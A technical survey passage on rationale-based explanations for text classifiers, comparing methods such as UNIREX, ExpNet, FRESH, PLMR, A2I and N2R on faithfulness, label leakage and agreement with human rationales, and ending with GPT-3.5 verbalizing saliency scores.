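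Brinner and Zarrieß still used human rationales to select the RTP model. They evaluated it repeatedly during training and kept the version that did best on classification and on agreement with those rationales. This probably matters less than training on the rationales would, but someone without any texts with human rationales would have to choose the version another way.

RTP's explanations of mistakes are harder to trust than its explanations of correct labels. The mask for "positive" learns what to include only from texts that really are positive, while training on other texts just keeps that mask small. If RTP wrongly labels a negative review as positive, its rationale comes from a mask that wasn't trained to explain such errors. The deletion tests don't show whether this is a problem, because they measure the probability of the correct label instead of the predicted one.

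### Training the classifier to fit the scorer

UNIREX, from Chan and colleagues, combines human rationales with losses for faithfulness. It trains a classifier and a scorer together, either with separate encoders or with a shared one. The complete loss has four parts:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha_c L_{\text{comp}}+\alpha_s L_{\text{suff}}+\alpha_p L_{\text{plaus}}$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the label, and $L_{\text{plaus}}$ penalizes the scorer for disagreeing with human rationales. The other two are versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency for training. If $\mathrm{CE}(x)$ is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label given the text $x$, and $r$ is the set of top-scoring words, then

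$$L_{\text{comp}}=\max\big(-m,\;\mathrm{CE}(x)-\mathrm{CE}(x\setminus r)\big)+m$$

Suppose "positive" has a probability of 0.90 on our full review and 0.35 without "superb", as in the first section. The two values of $\mathrm{CE}$ are 0.11 and 1.05, a difference of 0.94, so with a margin $m$ of 1 the loss is about 0.06. If removing "superb" left the probability unchanged, the loss would be 1. Once the difference reaches $m$, the loss is zero, and the classifier gains nothing by doing even worse without the rationale. $L_{\text{suff}}$ works the same way, with $\mathrm{CE}(r)-\mathrm{CE}(x)$ as the difference.

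These losses don't teach the scorer which words the classifier uses. Like DiffMask's hard votes, the selection of the top $k$ per cent of words has no useful gradient, so the losses cannot train the scorer through it. The layer that produces the scores learns only from human rationales, even if the encoders are shared and all the losses affect the common encoder. The faithfulness losses instead train the classifier to depend on whichever words the scorer has chosen.

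The results on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank show how much the classifier's adaptation contributes:

| What chooses the rationale | Are there faithfulness losses? | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | No | 0.119 | 0.258 | 93.8% |
| Scorer with its own encoder | No | 0.142 | 0.255 | 94.9% |
| Scorer with its own encoder | Yes | 0.319 | 0.167 | 93.8% |
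| Scorer with a shared encoder | Yes | 0.302 | 0.113 | 93.7% |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | 0.292 | 0.171 | 93.0% |
| Human rationales | Yes | 0.232 | 0.249 | 93.8% |
| Words that people did not mark | Yes | 0.242 | 0.357 | 93.5% |
| Random scores | Yes | 0.171 | 0.327 | 94.1% |

When the scorer has its own encoder, it learns only from human rationales in both the second and third rows. Comprehensiveness more than doubles when the faithfulness losses are present, so nearly all of that gain must come from the change in the classifier. Once the classifier has adapted, even random scores reach a comprehensiveness of 0.171, more than integrated gradients achieve on an ordinary classifier. However, the random scores have worse sufficiency, and Chan and colleagues used a rough version of integrated gradients with 3 steps instead of the usual 50. A classifier might gain comprehensiveness by becoming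 less confident whenever words are missing, and deletion tests are generally vulnerable to tricks of this kind.

UNIREX is therefore a way to build a classifier that relies on words people find convincing, seemingly with little loss of accuracy. It cannot explain a classifier that must stay unchanged. For example, if an organisation wanted to know whether its existing classifier used gender, UNIREX could produce a new classifier that might not use it, but wouldn't show whether the old one did.

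The scorer needs few human rationales. With rationales for only 0.5 per cent of the training texts, the area under the precision–recall curve (another measure of how well the scores rank marked words) was still around 0.75, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 when every text had a rationale. Chan and colleagues include some annotated texts in every training batch, so the same few texts are repeated many times.

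They also applied the sentiment models to other tasks without further training. On hate speech from the forum Stormfront, the version with separate encoders classified with an F1 of about 10 out of 100, so its labels were nearly useless. Its rationales still scored better than integrated gradients on an ordinary classifier, in both comprehensiveness (0.167 versus 0.135) and sufficiency (0.115 versus 0.245). This is possible because a rationale can faithfully show which words led to a wrong label.

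In a user study, five people rated how well the highlighted words in 50 texts fitted the predicted label. Rationales from the scorer with its own encoder averaged 3.96 out of 5, and human rationales averaged 4.00. The raters agreed only slightly with one another, so the study shows little more than that these rationales look reasonable.

### Learning only from marked words

*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, January 2026) introduces ExpNet, which relies more on human supervision. It leaves the classifier unchanged and uses no faithfulness losses. For each token, it takes the attention weights from [CLS] to the token and from the token to [CLS] in each of the twelve heads of BERT's last layer. A network with one hidden layer of 16 units turns these 24 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. The network has only 417 parameters and is trained to predict whether a person marked the token.

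Most tokens are unmarked, so a network could do fairly well by scoring every token low. Mihaila uses focal loss, which multiplies the loss on each token by $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. This reduces a token's loss to a hundredth of its normal value when $p=0.9$, but only to a quarter when $p=0.5$, so difficult tokens dominate training. The rationale consists of all tokens that score above 0.5, or the single highest-scoring token if none do.

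The raw attention and rollout scores discussed earlier combine attention by a fixed rule, whereas ExpNet learns which heads coincide with words people mark. To test whether this carries over to new tasks, Mihaila trained it on two datasets and tested it on a third. The three were HateXplain, SST-2 and CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, from which he used only the ungrammatical ones. These are the token F1 scores against human rationales:

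| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| LIME | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.290 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.287 | 0.342 | 0.345 |
| Raw attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| GAE (attention, gradients and relevance) | 0.350 | 0.354 | 0.391 |
| Grad-CAM (gradients at the last hidden layer) | 0.234 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

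ExpNet beats all thirteen comparison methods on each dataset. On HateXplain it scores 0.473, against 0.396 for the best of the others. It processes about 14 texts per second, while LIME takes eight seconds per text.

Much of the advantage seems to come from choosing how many words to mark. ExpNet chooses the number for each text, while the other methods had to mark a fixed number (3 words on SST-2, 9 on HateXplain and 15 on CoLA). On HateXplain, Grad-CAM had higher precision than ExpNet (0.521 against 0.466) but much lower recall (0.320 against 0.478). By these figures, Grad-CAM marked about 60 per cent as many words as people did, and ExpNet marked almost the same number as people. On SST-2, however, ExpNet marked more than twice as many words as people did, which raised its recall to 0.660 but lowered its precision to 0.285, below GAE's 0.391.

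The CoLA comparison is the least informative because many of the sentences are so short that selecting fifteen words means selecting the whole sentence. Several of the other methods marked practically every word, giving a recall of 1.000 and a precision of about 0.215, which explains why random selection beat all of them. When Mihaila compared rankings with a measure that needs no cutoff, ExpNet was best only on SST-2, and some gradient-based methods did slightly better on CoLA and HateXplain. So on HateXplain, ExpNet is better at producing a rationale of suitable length, but not at ranking the words.

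Some of ExpNet's training rationales came from a language model instead of people. SST-2 and CoLA had no marked words, so Mihaila had Claude 3.5 Sonnet mark the training texts, while people marked the test texts. The ExpNet he tested on HateXplain had therefore trained entirely on Claude's rationales. He had also chosen Claude and developed his prompting method by comparing its output with the human rationales in HateXplain, so the dataset was not completely new to the procedure.

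Mihaila also tried replacing the attention weights with hidden states, which contain far more information. This lowered F1 on all three datasets, to 0.352 on SST-2, 0.198 on CoLA and 0.334 on HateXplain. He had fine-tuned a separate BERT for each task, and the hidden states a scorer learns from in one model may look quite different in another. The attention weights evidently transfer better. On HateXplain, the weights from the tokens to [CLS] did better alone (0.503) than together with those from [CLS] to the tokens (0.473).

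It is less clear what ExpNet explains. Its 24 inputs come from the classifier, so its scores could reflect something about how the classifier works. But its training rewards scores that match the words people marked, whether or not the classifier used those words. UNIREX at least trains the classifier to rely on the chosen words, whereas nothing in ExpNet connects its scores to the prediction. Suppose one attention head focuses on sentiment words such as "superb", but the output layer of our hypothetical classifier ignores that head's contribution and relies on "acting". ExpNet could learn to rely on that head because people mark the same words, and would then highlight "superb".

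Mihaila did not test faithfulness. He objects to deletion tests because they produce unnatural inputs and because a model may compensate for the missing words, and he regards agreement with people as a more principled standard for high-stakes uses. These objections are serious, but they don't make agreement with people evidence about the classifier. He also trained and tested ExpNet only on texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, where the words a person would cite for the correct label are most likely to overlap with those the classifier relied on. Auditors are usually more concerned with the texts the classifier gets wrong.

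Like raw attention and rollout, ExpNet doesn't use the output layer. If we swapped the two rows of that layer's matrix, our classifier would label the review negative with probability 0.90, but ExpNet would still highlight the same words.

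## Classifiers that see only the selected words

Almost every classifier described so far reads the whole text before it predicts a label, so a word outside the rationale may still have influenced the prediction. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) tried to rule this out in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* by splitting the model in two. A selector reads the full text and chooses some of its words, and a classifier predicts the label from those words alone. (Papers also call the selector a generator or extractor, and the classifier a predictor.)

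### Training the two parts together

The selector gives every word a probability of being kept and samples a mask $z$ of zeros and ones from these probabilities. The classifier receives only the words whose mask value is 1. Lei and colleagues worked with beer reviews, where the label $y$ is a rating scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Both parts minimize the same cost:

$$\text{cost}(z,x,y)=(\hat y-y)^2+\lambda_1\sum_t z_t+\lambda_2\sum_t|z_t-z_{t-1}|$$

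Here $\hat y$ is the rating that the classifier predicts from the selected words. The $\lambda_1$ term penalizes length by counting those words, and the $\lambda_2$ term penalizes fragmentation by counting how often the mask switches between keeping and dropping. In our review, "thin, acting, superb" and "acting is superb" both contain three words, but selecting the scattered words takes five switches and selecting the phrase takes one. For labels such as "positive", later papers replace the squared error with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label.

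The classifier can learn from ordinary gradients, but a hard choice between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, as with DiffMask's votes. Lei and colleagues therefore sample a few masks for each text and use the identity

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E_z[\text{cost}]=\mathbb E_z\big[\text{cost}\cdot\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z\mid x)\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the selector's parameters. Each training step lowers the probability of every sampled mask in proportion to its cost. If keeping "superb" costs 0.1 and keeping "plot" costs 0.6 (invented figures), the step pushes against "plot" with six times the weight, so "superb" gains on it. The estimates are noisy, because even our nine-word review has 512 possible masks and training tries only a few of them. Jain and colleagues describe the result as high variance and great sensitivity to the training settings. Most later papers use a sampling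 method with approximate gradients instead.

Training needs no human rationales. To evaluate the selector, Lei and colleagues used about 1,000 reviews in which people had noted which aspect of the beer each sentence described. When the selector kept 14 per cent of the words to predict the rating for appearance, 96.3 per cent of the kept words came from sentences about appearance. An attention-based model reached 80.6 per cent with a similar number of words. For smell, the selector reached 95.1 per cent and the attention-based model 88.4 per cent, and for palate they reached 80.2 and 65.3 per cent. The test is lenient because any token in the right sentence counts as correct, even a comma.

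### What the split does and does not guarantee

The classifier receives only the words that the selector keeps. If the selector keeps only "superb", for example, the classifier does not receive "acting". This guarantee is stronger than any that an importance score offers, and it holds however complicated the classifier is.

However, the selector has read the whole text, including "acting", and its choice of words can depend on any of it. Suppose it learns to keep a full stop from every positive review and a comma from every negative one. The classifier then only has to learn that a full stop means "positive". The label will be right and the classifier will have used only the full stop, but the selector will have determined the label from the whole text, and nothing explains how. This problem is called label leakage. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025)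 show a real case, which they admit they cherry-picked, where the selector's entire rationale for a positive rating of a beer's appearance was a full stop.

The usual training objective does nothing to discourage such a code. Researchers describe it as maximizing the mutual information between the label $Y$ and the selected words $Z$:

$$I(Y;Z)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid Z)$$

where $H(Y)$ measures the uncertainty about the label before reading anything and $H(Y\mid Z)$ the uncertainty that remains after reading $Z$. The lowest cross-entropy that any classifier can reach from $Z$ is exactly $H(Y\mid Z)$, so minimizing cross-entropy maximizes mutual information. With equally common labels, $H(Y)$ is 0.693. A perfect punctuation code removes all of it. Honest rationales would usually remove less, since "superb" sometimes appears in a negative review, so the code gets the better score.

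A selector can also drift into a bad solution without any elaborate code, a failure known as degeneration. Early in training it chooses words almost at random, and a powerful classifier may fit accidental patterns in those choices. Repeating those patterns then lowers the selector's loss, and the classifier relies on them even more. Most remedies give the classifier some information about the full text during training. One of them, folded rationalization (FR), uses a single encoder for the selector and the classifier, so that the classifier cannot specialize entirely in the selector's odd fragments. Liu and colleagues say these methods still sometimes fail. The self-training method in the previous section avoids the problem by never training its classifier on the masked texts.

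The design also requires a new model, so, like UNIREX, it cannot explain a classifier that an organization already uses. *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes the design's purpose as explaining the connection between texts and labels in a dataset, not the output of a particular model.

### FRESH: training the parts separately

Jain and colleagues avoid joint training altogether in FRESH, which works in three steps:

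1. A BERT classifier learns to predict labels from full texts. Its only purpose is to provide importance scores, for example from attention weights or gradients.
2. A selector turns the scores into rationales, either by taking the top-scoring words or the best contiguous span, or by training a second BERT model to imitate those choices.
3. A new classifier learns to predict labels from the rationales alone.

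The importance scores don't have to be faithful to the first model. If its attention weights are highest on "superb" when it really relied on "acting", the third model still receives only "superb", so that word is still an accurate account of its input. However, this explanation applies only to the third model and doesn't establish what the first relied on.

This arrangement is much easier to train than Lei and colleagues' design because each step is an ordinary supervised problem. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, where every method used BERT, variants of FRESH also predicted labels more accurately than jointly trained models. The main weakness of FRESH is that the final classifier is less accurate when the scores are poor, as in the IMDB experiment in the first section.

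Jain and colleagues call FRESH faithful by construction, which is true in the narrow sense that the final classifier received no other text. Separate training also removes the incentive to develop a code for the label, since the selector is not rewarded for the final classifier's success. But leakage is still possible, because the scores come from a model that processes the whole review and can predict its label. For example, the attention might happen to fall on full stops more often in positive reviews, and the final classifier would learn that pattern.

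### Why pretrained encoders make it harder

Replacing a small recurrent network with BERT ought to help, since BERT is much better at understanding text. For jointly trained selectors it often does the opposite. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) reports that most recent models of this kind fail to find the true rationale with large pretrained encoders. Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared several designs in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*. The table gives the token F1 against human rationales for the aroma of beers, where a GRU is a small recurrent network similar to an LSTM:

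| Design | GRU, one layer | GRU, three layers | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' design | 41.8 | 44.9 | 32.0 |
| INVRAT (rationales that predict equally well in different groups of texts) | 44.1 | 45.0 | 33.2 |
| FR (shared encoder) | 50.2 | 53.7 | 39.5 |
| G-RAT (an extra module guides the selection) | 52.9 | 56.5 | 38.4 |

Adding two more GRU layers improves every design, but each design scores about 10 to 15 points lower with BERT than with the one-layer GRU. Some of that gap may come from the data, because three of the BERT figures are identical to results that Yuan and colleagues elsewhere credit to another paper, *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (2023).

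They also counted how often the BERT version predicted the right label from a nearly useless rationale. They counted a rationale as nearly useless if it overlapped with the human one by no more than 20 per cent and at least 30 per cent of it was punctuation, prepositions, pronouns, articles or conjunctions. This happened in 47.7 per cent of the test texts. When such tokens had to make up at least half of the rationale, the share was 12.4 per cent.

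Yuan and colleagues' main explanation is that BERT's final hidden states are too similar for a selector to tell the words apart. They measure this similarity by calculating the variance of each hidden-state dimension across all the tokens in a text and adding up the variances, so a smaller total means more similar hidden states. In BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA (a related encoder), the total was much smaller in the last layer than in the others.

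This fits the mixing described in the first section, but the total variance also shrinks if all the vectors become shorter, even when their directions differ as much as before. Brunner and colleagues could still match most of pretrained BERT's final hidden states to the right input tokens, so a selector could in principle distinguish most words.

Yuan and colleagues' other explanation is that reviewers who like a beer's appearance often like its aroma too, so words about aroma help to predict the appearance rating. They trained a GRU and a BERT classifier to predict appearance equally well, then tested both on aroma and palate ratings. BERT did better, although it had never trained on these aspects. A selector with BERT can therefore reach a low loss by choosing words about the wrong aspect.

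### Splitting one encoder in the middle

Yuan and colleagues' method, PLMR, uses the lower layers of a single encoder as the selector and the upper layers as the classifier. In 12-layer BERT, the first seven layers select and the last five classify. The selector thus works with hidden states from the middle of the encoder, where they are less alike.

The last two of the seven selecting layers also remove tokens gradually. After each of them, a small network selects the tokens to keep and sets the hidden states of the others to zero. If the final rationale should contain 10 per cent of the tokens, the first removal might leave 55 per cent and the second 10 per cent. Irrelevant words then have fewer layers in which to mix with the important ones.

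During training, the classifier also predicts the label from the hidden states of the full text. An additional loss penalizes the model when the rationale predicts the label less well than the full text does. This should make rationales less likely to succeed only through an accidental pattern, because the same classifier must also predict labels from ordinary text. After training, the model predicts the label from the rationale alone.

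With rationales of 10 per cent of the text, PLMR reached an F1 of 56.8 for appearance, 64.0 for aroma and 50.2 for palate, compared with 39.0, 49.1 and 38.1 for the best earlier BERT method. Without the losses based on the full text, the scores were 55.0, 59.5 and 47.1, so most of the improvement comes from the selector. Yuan and colleagues also varied how many of the encoder's layers did the selecting, and seven worked best. They take this as support for their account of similar hidden states, but changing the number of selecting layers also changes how many are left for classification, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

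A more basic question is whether PLMR's upper layers receive the selected input words or their hidden states from the lower layers. Yuan and colleagues' formulas multiply the mask by the input words, which would preserve the guarantee. But BERT's upper layers learned in pretraining to process hidden states from the layers below, and PLMR gives them hidden states when it classifies the full text. If they also receive hidden states for the selected tokens, the guarantee is lost, because by the seventh layer the vector for "superb" contains a good deal of information about "acting" and "thin". PLMR would then be closer to the soft attention methods in the previous section than to Lei and colleagues' design.

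### Correlations that the selector creates

Correlated ratings are a flaw in the data, but *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* argues that a selector can produce misleading correlations even when the data contain none. Two things that are independent in the whole dataset may not be independent in a selection from it. For example, suppose full stops are equally common in positive and negative reviews, so they don't help predict the label. If the selector happens to keep full stops more often from positive reviews, then a full stop among the selected words does predict "positive".

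To show how easily a classifier picks up meaningless patterns, Liu and colleagues removed the prediction loss from a selector's training, so that it chose about 10 per cent of each review at random. A classifier trained on these fragments still reached about 95 per cent accuracy on the aroma training data. The fragments contained little sentiment, since a classifier trained on full reviews was only about 58 per cent accurate on them.

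The classifier did poorly on new reviews because it had largely memorized its training data. The 95 per cent therefore reflects ordinary overfitting and is not proof of a code that works in general. The experiment still shows how degeneration can begin. During joint training, the selector learns from the classifier's loss on the training data, and this loss can be very low even when the rationales are meaningless.

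The proposed remedy, A2I, adds an attacker, a second selector that tries to make the classifier wrong. For two labels, it works as follows:

1. The attacker selects words from each review and learns to make the classifier predict the opposite label.
2. The classifier learns to give both labels a probability of 0.5 when it receives the attacker's words.
3. The selector and classifier also continue their normal joint training.

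If the classifier treats a full stop as a sign of praise, the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative review and get the label "positive". The second step then trains the classifier to treat full stops as uninformative, so the selector no longer gains anything by choosing them.

An obvious difficulty is that many reviews contain real evidence for both labels. In our review the attacker could select "thin" and get the label "negative" without exploiting any meaningless pattern. The second step would then teach the classifier to be less certain about a word that really is negative. Liu and colleagues show that this harm is limited. Suppose the selector picks a positive phrase from a share $a$ of the positive reviews, and the attacker picks the same phrase from a share $b$ of the negative ones. If the two labels are equally common, the classifier's best prediction for the phrase is

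$$\frac{1\cdot a+0.5\cdot b}{a+b}$$

which is at least 0.75 as long as $b$ is no larger than $a$. The classifier loses confidence but still gives the right label.

The attacker succeeded very often against an ordinary jointly trained model, but only about 50 per cent of the time against A2I, which is no better than chance. Neither figure is conclusive evidence about meaningless patterns, because some of the successful attacks may have used words like "thin", and the A2I classifier had been trained specifically to output 0.5 in response to this attacker.

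The improvement in the rationales is better evidence. With GRUs, A2I raised the F1 of Lei and colleagues' design in all nine beer experiments (three aspects at three rationale lengths). For appearance with 10 per cent of the words selected, F1 rose from 48.8 to 57.8. For service in hotel reviews, it rose from 33.5 to 47.1. Added to FR with BERT, A2I raised F1 from 26.4 to 33.6 for appearance, from 34.8 to 40.5 for aroma and from 30.9 to 33.3 for palate. Each text experiment used a single random starting point, but F1 improved in so many settings that luck is an unlikely explanation.

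### Diminishing returns from mutual information

All the methods above train the selector to lower the prediction loss. *Breaking Free from MMI*, also led by Wei Liu, argues that lowering this loss is a poor way to find a complete rationale, because selecting the first few good words already removes nearly all of it.

Take "acting is superb" as the complete rationale, with invented probabilities:

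| Words given to the classifier | Probability of "positive" | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| superb | 0.95 | 0.051 |
| acting is superb | 0.99 | 0.010 |

Finding "superb" lowers the loss by 0.642, while finding the other two words lowers it by only 0.041. The gradient with respect to the output layer's score for "positive" has a size of one minus the probability of "positive", so it also falls, from 0.50 to 0.05 and then to 0.01.

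In most recent papers, the loss penalizes any departure from a chosen length, such as 15 per cent of the words, instead of rewarding the shortest possible rationale. Once the selector has picked "superb" in a review, it must still pick other words to reach that length, and the loss hardly depends on whether it picks "acting" or "plot".

The problem also exists in the mutual information itself. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are two parts of a rationale, then

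$$I(Y;R_1,R_2)=I(Y;R_1)+I(Y;R_2\mid R_1)$$

The last term is what $R_2$ adds once $R_1$ is known. If each part alone revealed the label perfectly, the second would add nothing. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that two parts can also be more informative together than separately. In "not bad", for instance, neither word alone has the meaning of the pair.

One experiment tested for diminishing returns by replacing some of the words in human rationales with random words from the same review. A trained classifier became more accurate as the share of genuine rationale words increased, but the gains slowed once that share passed about 60 per cent. The norm, or length, of the classifier's internal representation instead grew faster as the rationale became more complete.

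### Selecting words by the norm

The new method, N2R (short for "norm to rationale"), uses this norm to train the selector. The two parts have separate objectives:

$$\text{selector: }\min\,-\log\lVert \mathrm{Enc}(Z)\rVert_2,\qquad \text{classifier: }\min\,-\log p(y\mid Z)$$

$\mathrm{Enc}(Z)$ is the vector that the classifier's encoder produces from the selected words, before the output layer. The penalties for length and fragmentation are unchanged. Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the selector chooses words and the classifier learns to predict the label from them, with no gradient flowing back to the selector. In the second, the classifier stays fixed while the selector learns to choose words that give $\mathrm{Enc}(Z)$ a larger norm.

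The argument for using the norm comes from research on inputs that differ from a network's training data. A trained weight matrix usually responds strongly to only some directions in the input space. An input that contains something the network has learned tends to point in those directions and produces a long output vector. An unfamiliar input tends to be nearly at right angles to them, as random vectors in high-dimensional spaces usually are to each other, and produces a short one. Liu and colleagues give a small example:

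$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\0&1&1\\0&0&1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad (1,0,0,0)\,M=(1,1,1),\qquad (0,0,0,1)\,M=(0,0,0)$$

The first input produces a vector of length $\sqrt3$. The second produces the zero vector, because the last row of the matrix is all zeros. If each genuine rationale word contributes equally and every other word contributes nothing, the norm should be proportional to the share of genuine words, so half the rationale would give half the norm.

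Their own measurements are far from this. For aroma, the norm increased only from about 3.6 with entirely random words to 4.1 with the full human rationale. For hotel service, it increased from about 2.8 to 4.4. So the network does not ignore random words from the same review, perhaps because they also contain sentiment. Liu and colleagues say that their assumption may not hold in practice and claim only that the trend is right, which it is in both cases.

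In N2R, the selector's loss doesn't contain the label, so signalling the label with full stops and commas doesn't directly lower that loss. The paper doesn't emphasize this advantage. Degeneration is still possible. If the classifier learns early to rely on punctuation, punctuation may produce long vectors, and the selector will then choose more of it. Like many importance scores, the norm has no sign, so it doesn't show which label a word supports.

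### The norm of a BERT vector

The argument is harder to apply to BERT because every BERT layer ends with layer normalization, the rescaling step described earlier. It gives the 768 numbers in each token's vector a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the vector's length is always $\sqrt{768}\approx 27.7$, whether the token is "superb" or "the". BERT then multiplies each of the 768 positions by a learned factor and adds a learned constant, using the same factors and constants for every token. The final length can therefore vary somewhat, but only because tokens differ in how their values are spread over the positions.

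The meaning of the norm then depends on pooling, the step that combines the token vectors into one. Liu and colleagues describe $\mathrm{Enc}(Z)$ only as the encoder's final-layer representation and don't state how they pool it. If they use the [CLS] vector, its length depends almost entirely on the learned factors and constants, so an unfamiliar input cannot shrink it towards zero as it does in the example above.

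If N2R averages BERT's token vectors, the norm of the average depends mainly on how similar those vectors are. Without the learned factors and constants in layer normalization, two vectors that point in the same direction have an average of length 27.7, while two at right angles have an average of length 19.6. Maximizing the norm would then favour words with similar hidden states. This might still help to find a coherent passage about one aspect of a beer, but not through the mechanism that motivates N2R. The norms of about 3 to 5 in the replacement experiment probably come from a GRU, which has no layer normalization, so they don't show what determines the norm in BERT.

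### How well N2R does

Whatever the mechanism, N2R did well with BERT. The table shows token F1 for beer reviews when the selector keeps about 10 per cent of the words:

| Method | Appearance | Aroma |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' design | 25.2 | 32.0 |
| A2R (the classifier also gets a softened version of the full text) | 34.3 | 41.2 |
| INVRAT | 36.7 | 33.2 |
| CR (looks for words that determine the label, not ones that merely accompany it) | 39.0 | 49.1 |
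| N2R | 49.9 | 57.6 |
| PLMR | 56.8 | 64.0 |

N2R beat CR, the best baseline in its paper, by 10.9 points for appearance and 8.5 for aroma. It classified about as accurately as an ordinary BERT classifier given the full text (93.5 against 93.0 per cent for appearance, and 91.0 against 91.6 per cent for aroma). Yuan and colleagues' PLMR, which the N2R paper doesn't include, scored higher than N2R.

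Liu and colleagues copied the results for the four baselines from *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, which introduced CR, and matched its main settings. However, the two papers seem to use different F1 calculations. N2R's F1 scores are exactly what its average precision and recall give, but CR's are lower than its averages give. For appearance, CR's precision of 59.7 and recall of 31.6 give an F1 of 41.3, but the reported score is 39.0. For aroma, its averages give 51.9, but the reported score is 49.1. If both methods' F1 scores were calculated from their averages, N2R would lead by about 8.6 points for appearance and 5.7 for aroma. That is still a clear improvement, though the lead for aroma is not much larger than the standard deviation of 4.5 points across N2R's five runs.

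The choice of data matters even more. The A2I paper also takes its BERT results for CR from *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, again for rationales of about 10 per cent, but reports 28.0 and 39.0, probably from a different experiment. Yuan and colleagues report 56.8 for PLMR on appearance when comparing it with BERT methods and 70.0 when comparing it with GRU methods, although both comparisons use a BERT encoder for PLMR and rationales of almost the same length. A difference of a few points between papers is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

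The comparisons with GRUs are more reliable, because Liu and colleagues ran those methods themselves and gave N2R the settings they had tuned for Lei and colleagues' design. The rationales contained about 15 per cent of the words:

| Selector's objective | Beer appearance | Beer aroma | Hotel service | Hotel cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (Lei and colleagues' design) | 66.5 | 65.8 | 46.8 | 35.6 |
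| Cross-entropy with A2I | 67.1 | 67.6 | 47.1 | 36.5 |
| Norm (N2R) | 72.7 | 68.7 | 48.6 | 39.8 |
| Cross-entropy and norm | 75.2 | 71.3 | 49.5 | 40.4 |

Using the norm alone improves results by 1.8 to 6.2 points, and combining the two objectives works best on all four datasets. This supports the account of diminishing returns. Cross-entropy guides the selector strongly at first, when it has found few of the right words, and the norm gives stronger guidance later.

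They also compared N2R with Llama 3.1 8B, a small text generator from 2024. After they fine-tuned Llama on the labels, its rationales scored well below N2R's for appearance (60.2) and aroma (59.8), but higher than N2R's for hotel service (53.3). Llama's rationales had no length limit. For the beer reviews, they were more precise than N2R's but missed more of the marked words.

All these scores measure agreement with human rationales, which is not evidence of faithfulness. *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (2024), an earlier paper in which the same group looked for an alternative objective, defends the measure on the grounds that annotators label an aspect by looking at the words that determine it. Overlap may therefore be a reasonable test of whether a selector has found the relevant part of a beer review, but it doesn't show whether the selector inferred the label before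 passing those words on.

Because the norm doesn't depend on the output layer, Liu and colleagues suggest that it could also be used to examine pretrained encoders without fine-tuning, which they leave for future work. A long vector from such an encoder could at most show which words it learned to represent strongly in pretraining, and these may not be the words that matter for a particular label. In an encoder like BERT, the rescaling step would be an obstacle here too.

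## Passing rationales to a system that writes explanations

A rationale such as "acting is superb" shows which words mattered but not how they support the label, and most people find a long list of importance scores hard to interpret. Researchers therefore pass rationales to a text generator, which writes a free-text explanation in full sentences. This adds a second possible source of error, because the generator may misdescribe the rationale even when the rationale describes the classifier accurately.

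### Turning scores into sentences

The simplest method is verbalization, which puts the words and their scores into a template or a prompt. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues, 2022) compared templates with prompts, using integrated gradients scores from BERT classifiers for film reviews (IMDb) and news topics (AG News).

Their template system needs no language model. A program searches the text for high-scoring words, groups of nearby words and contiguous spans, then inserts the best ones into sentences such as "The words … and … are most important". It prefers selections with high coverage, which is the share of the total score that belongs to the cited words:

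$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{cited}}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|}$$

The output is repetitive, but the program can only cite words that are in the text. If the explanation is misleading, that is mainly because of the scores or what the template leaves out.

For the prompt version, GPT-3.5 received the predicted label and the full text with a score in brackets after each word, as in "definitely (0.75) a (0.14)". Its instructions were to explain the prediction briefly using the scores. The explanation may not reflect how the classifier made its prediction, because GPT-3.5 can come up with a reason from the text and label alone.

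Ten people with a background in computational linguistics tried to guess BERT's label for 80 short reviews and 120 news articles, using the text and one explanation. Feldhus and colleagues had removed the label names from GPT-3.5's explanations. The share of correct guesses measures simulatability, which is how well an explanation helps someone predict the model's output. The participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7.

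| Explanation | Reviews: labels guessed | Helpfulness | Ease | News: labels guessed | Helpfulness | Ease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat-map | 90.8% | 4.73 | 4.35 | 79.8% | 5.26 | 5.02 |
| Extracted words | 85.9% | 4.19 | 4.00 | – | – | – |
| Template | 87.5% | 4.46 | 4.67 | 79.5% | 4.65 | 4.90 |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.1% | 5.80 | 5.88 | 77.6% | 5.63 | 5.77 |

GPT-3.5's explanations got the highest ratings on both datasets, but on news, people who read them guessed the label correctly slightly less often than people who saw heat maps. A high rating therefore doesn't show that an explanation taught people much about the classifier.

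GPT-3.5's success on reviews is also less impressive than it looks. When BERT labelled a review wrongly, people guessed its label 84.7 per cent of the time with GPT-3.5's explanation, compared with 63.9 per cent with a template. But in 55 per cent of these cases, GPT-3.5's explanation cast doubt on BERT's prediction, although the prompt hadn't asked for this. With only two labels, that doubt almost reveals the answer, and GPT-3.5 could easily have based it on the review itself.

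GPT-3.5 also misinterpreted negative scores in 27.5 per cent of the reviews, apparently because it confused them with negative sentiment. In one business article it called "group" and "growth" important, although they were among the lowest-scoring words. In one review it changed "good premise" to "bad premise".

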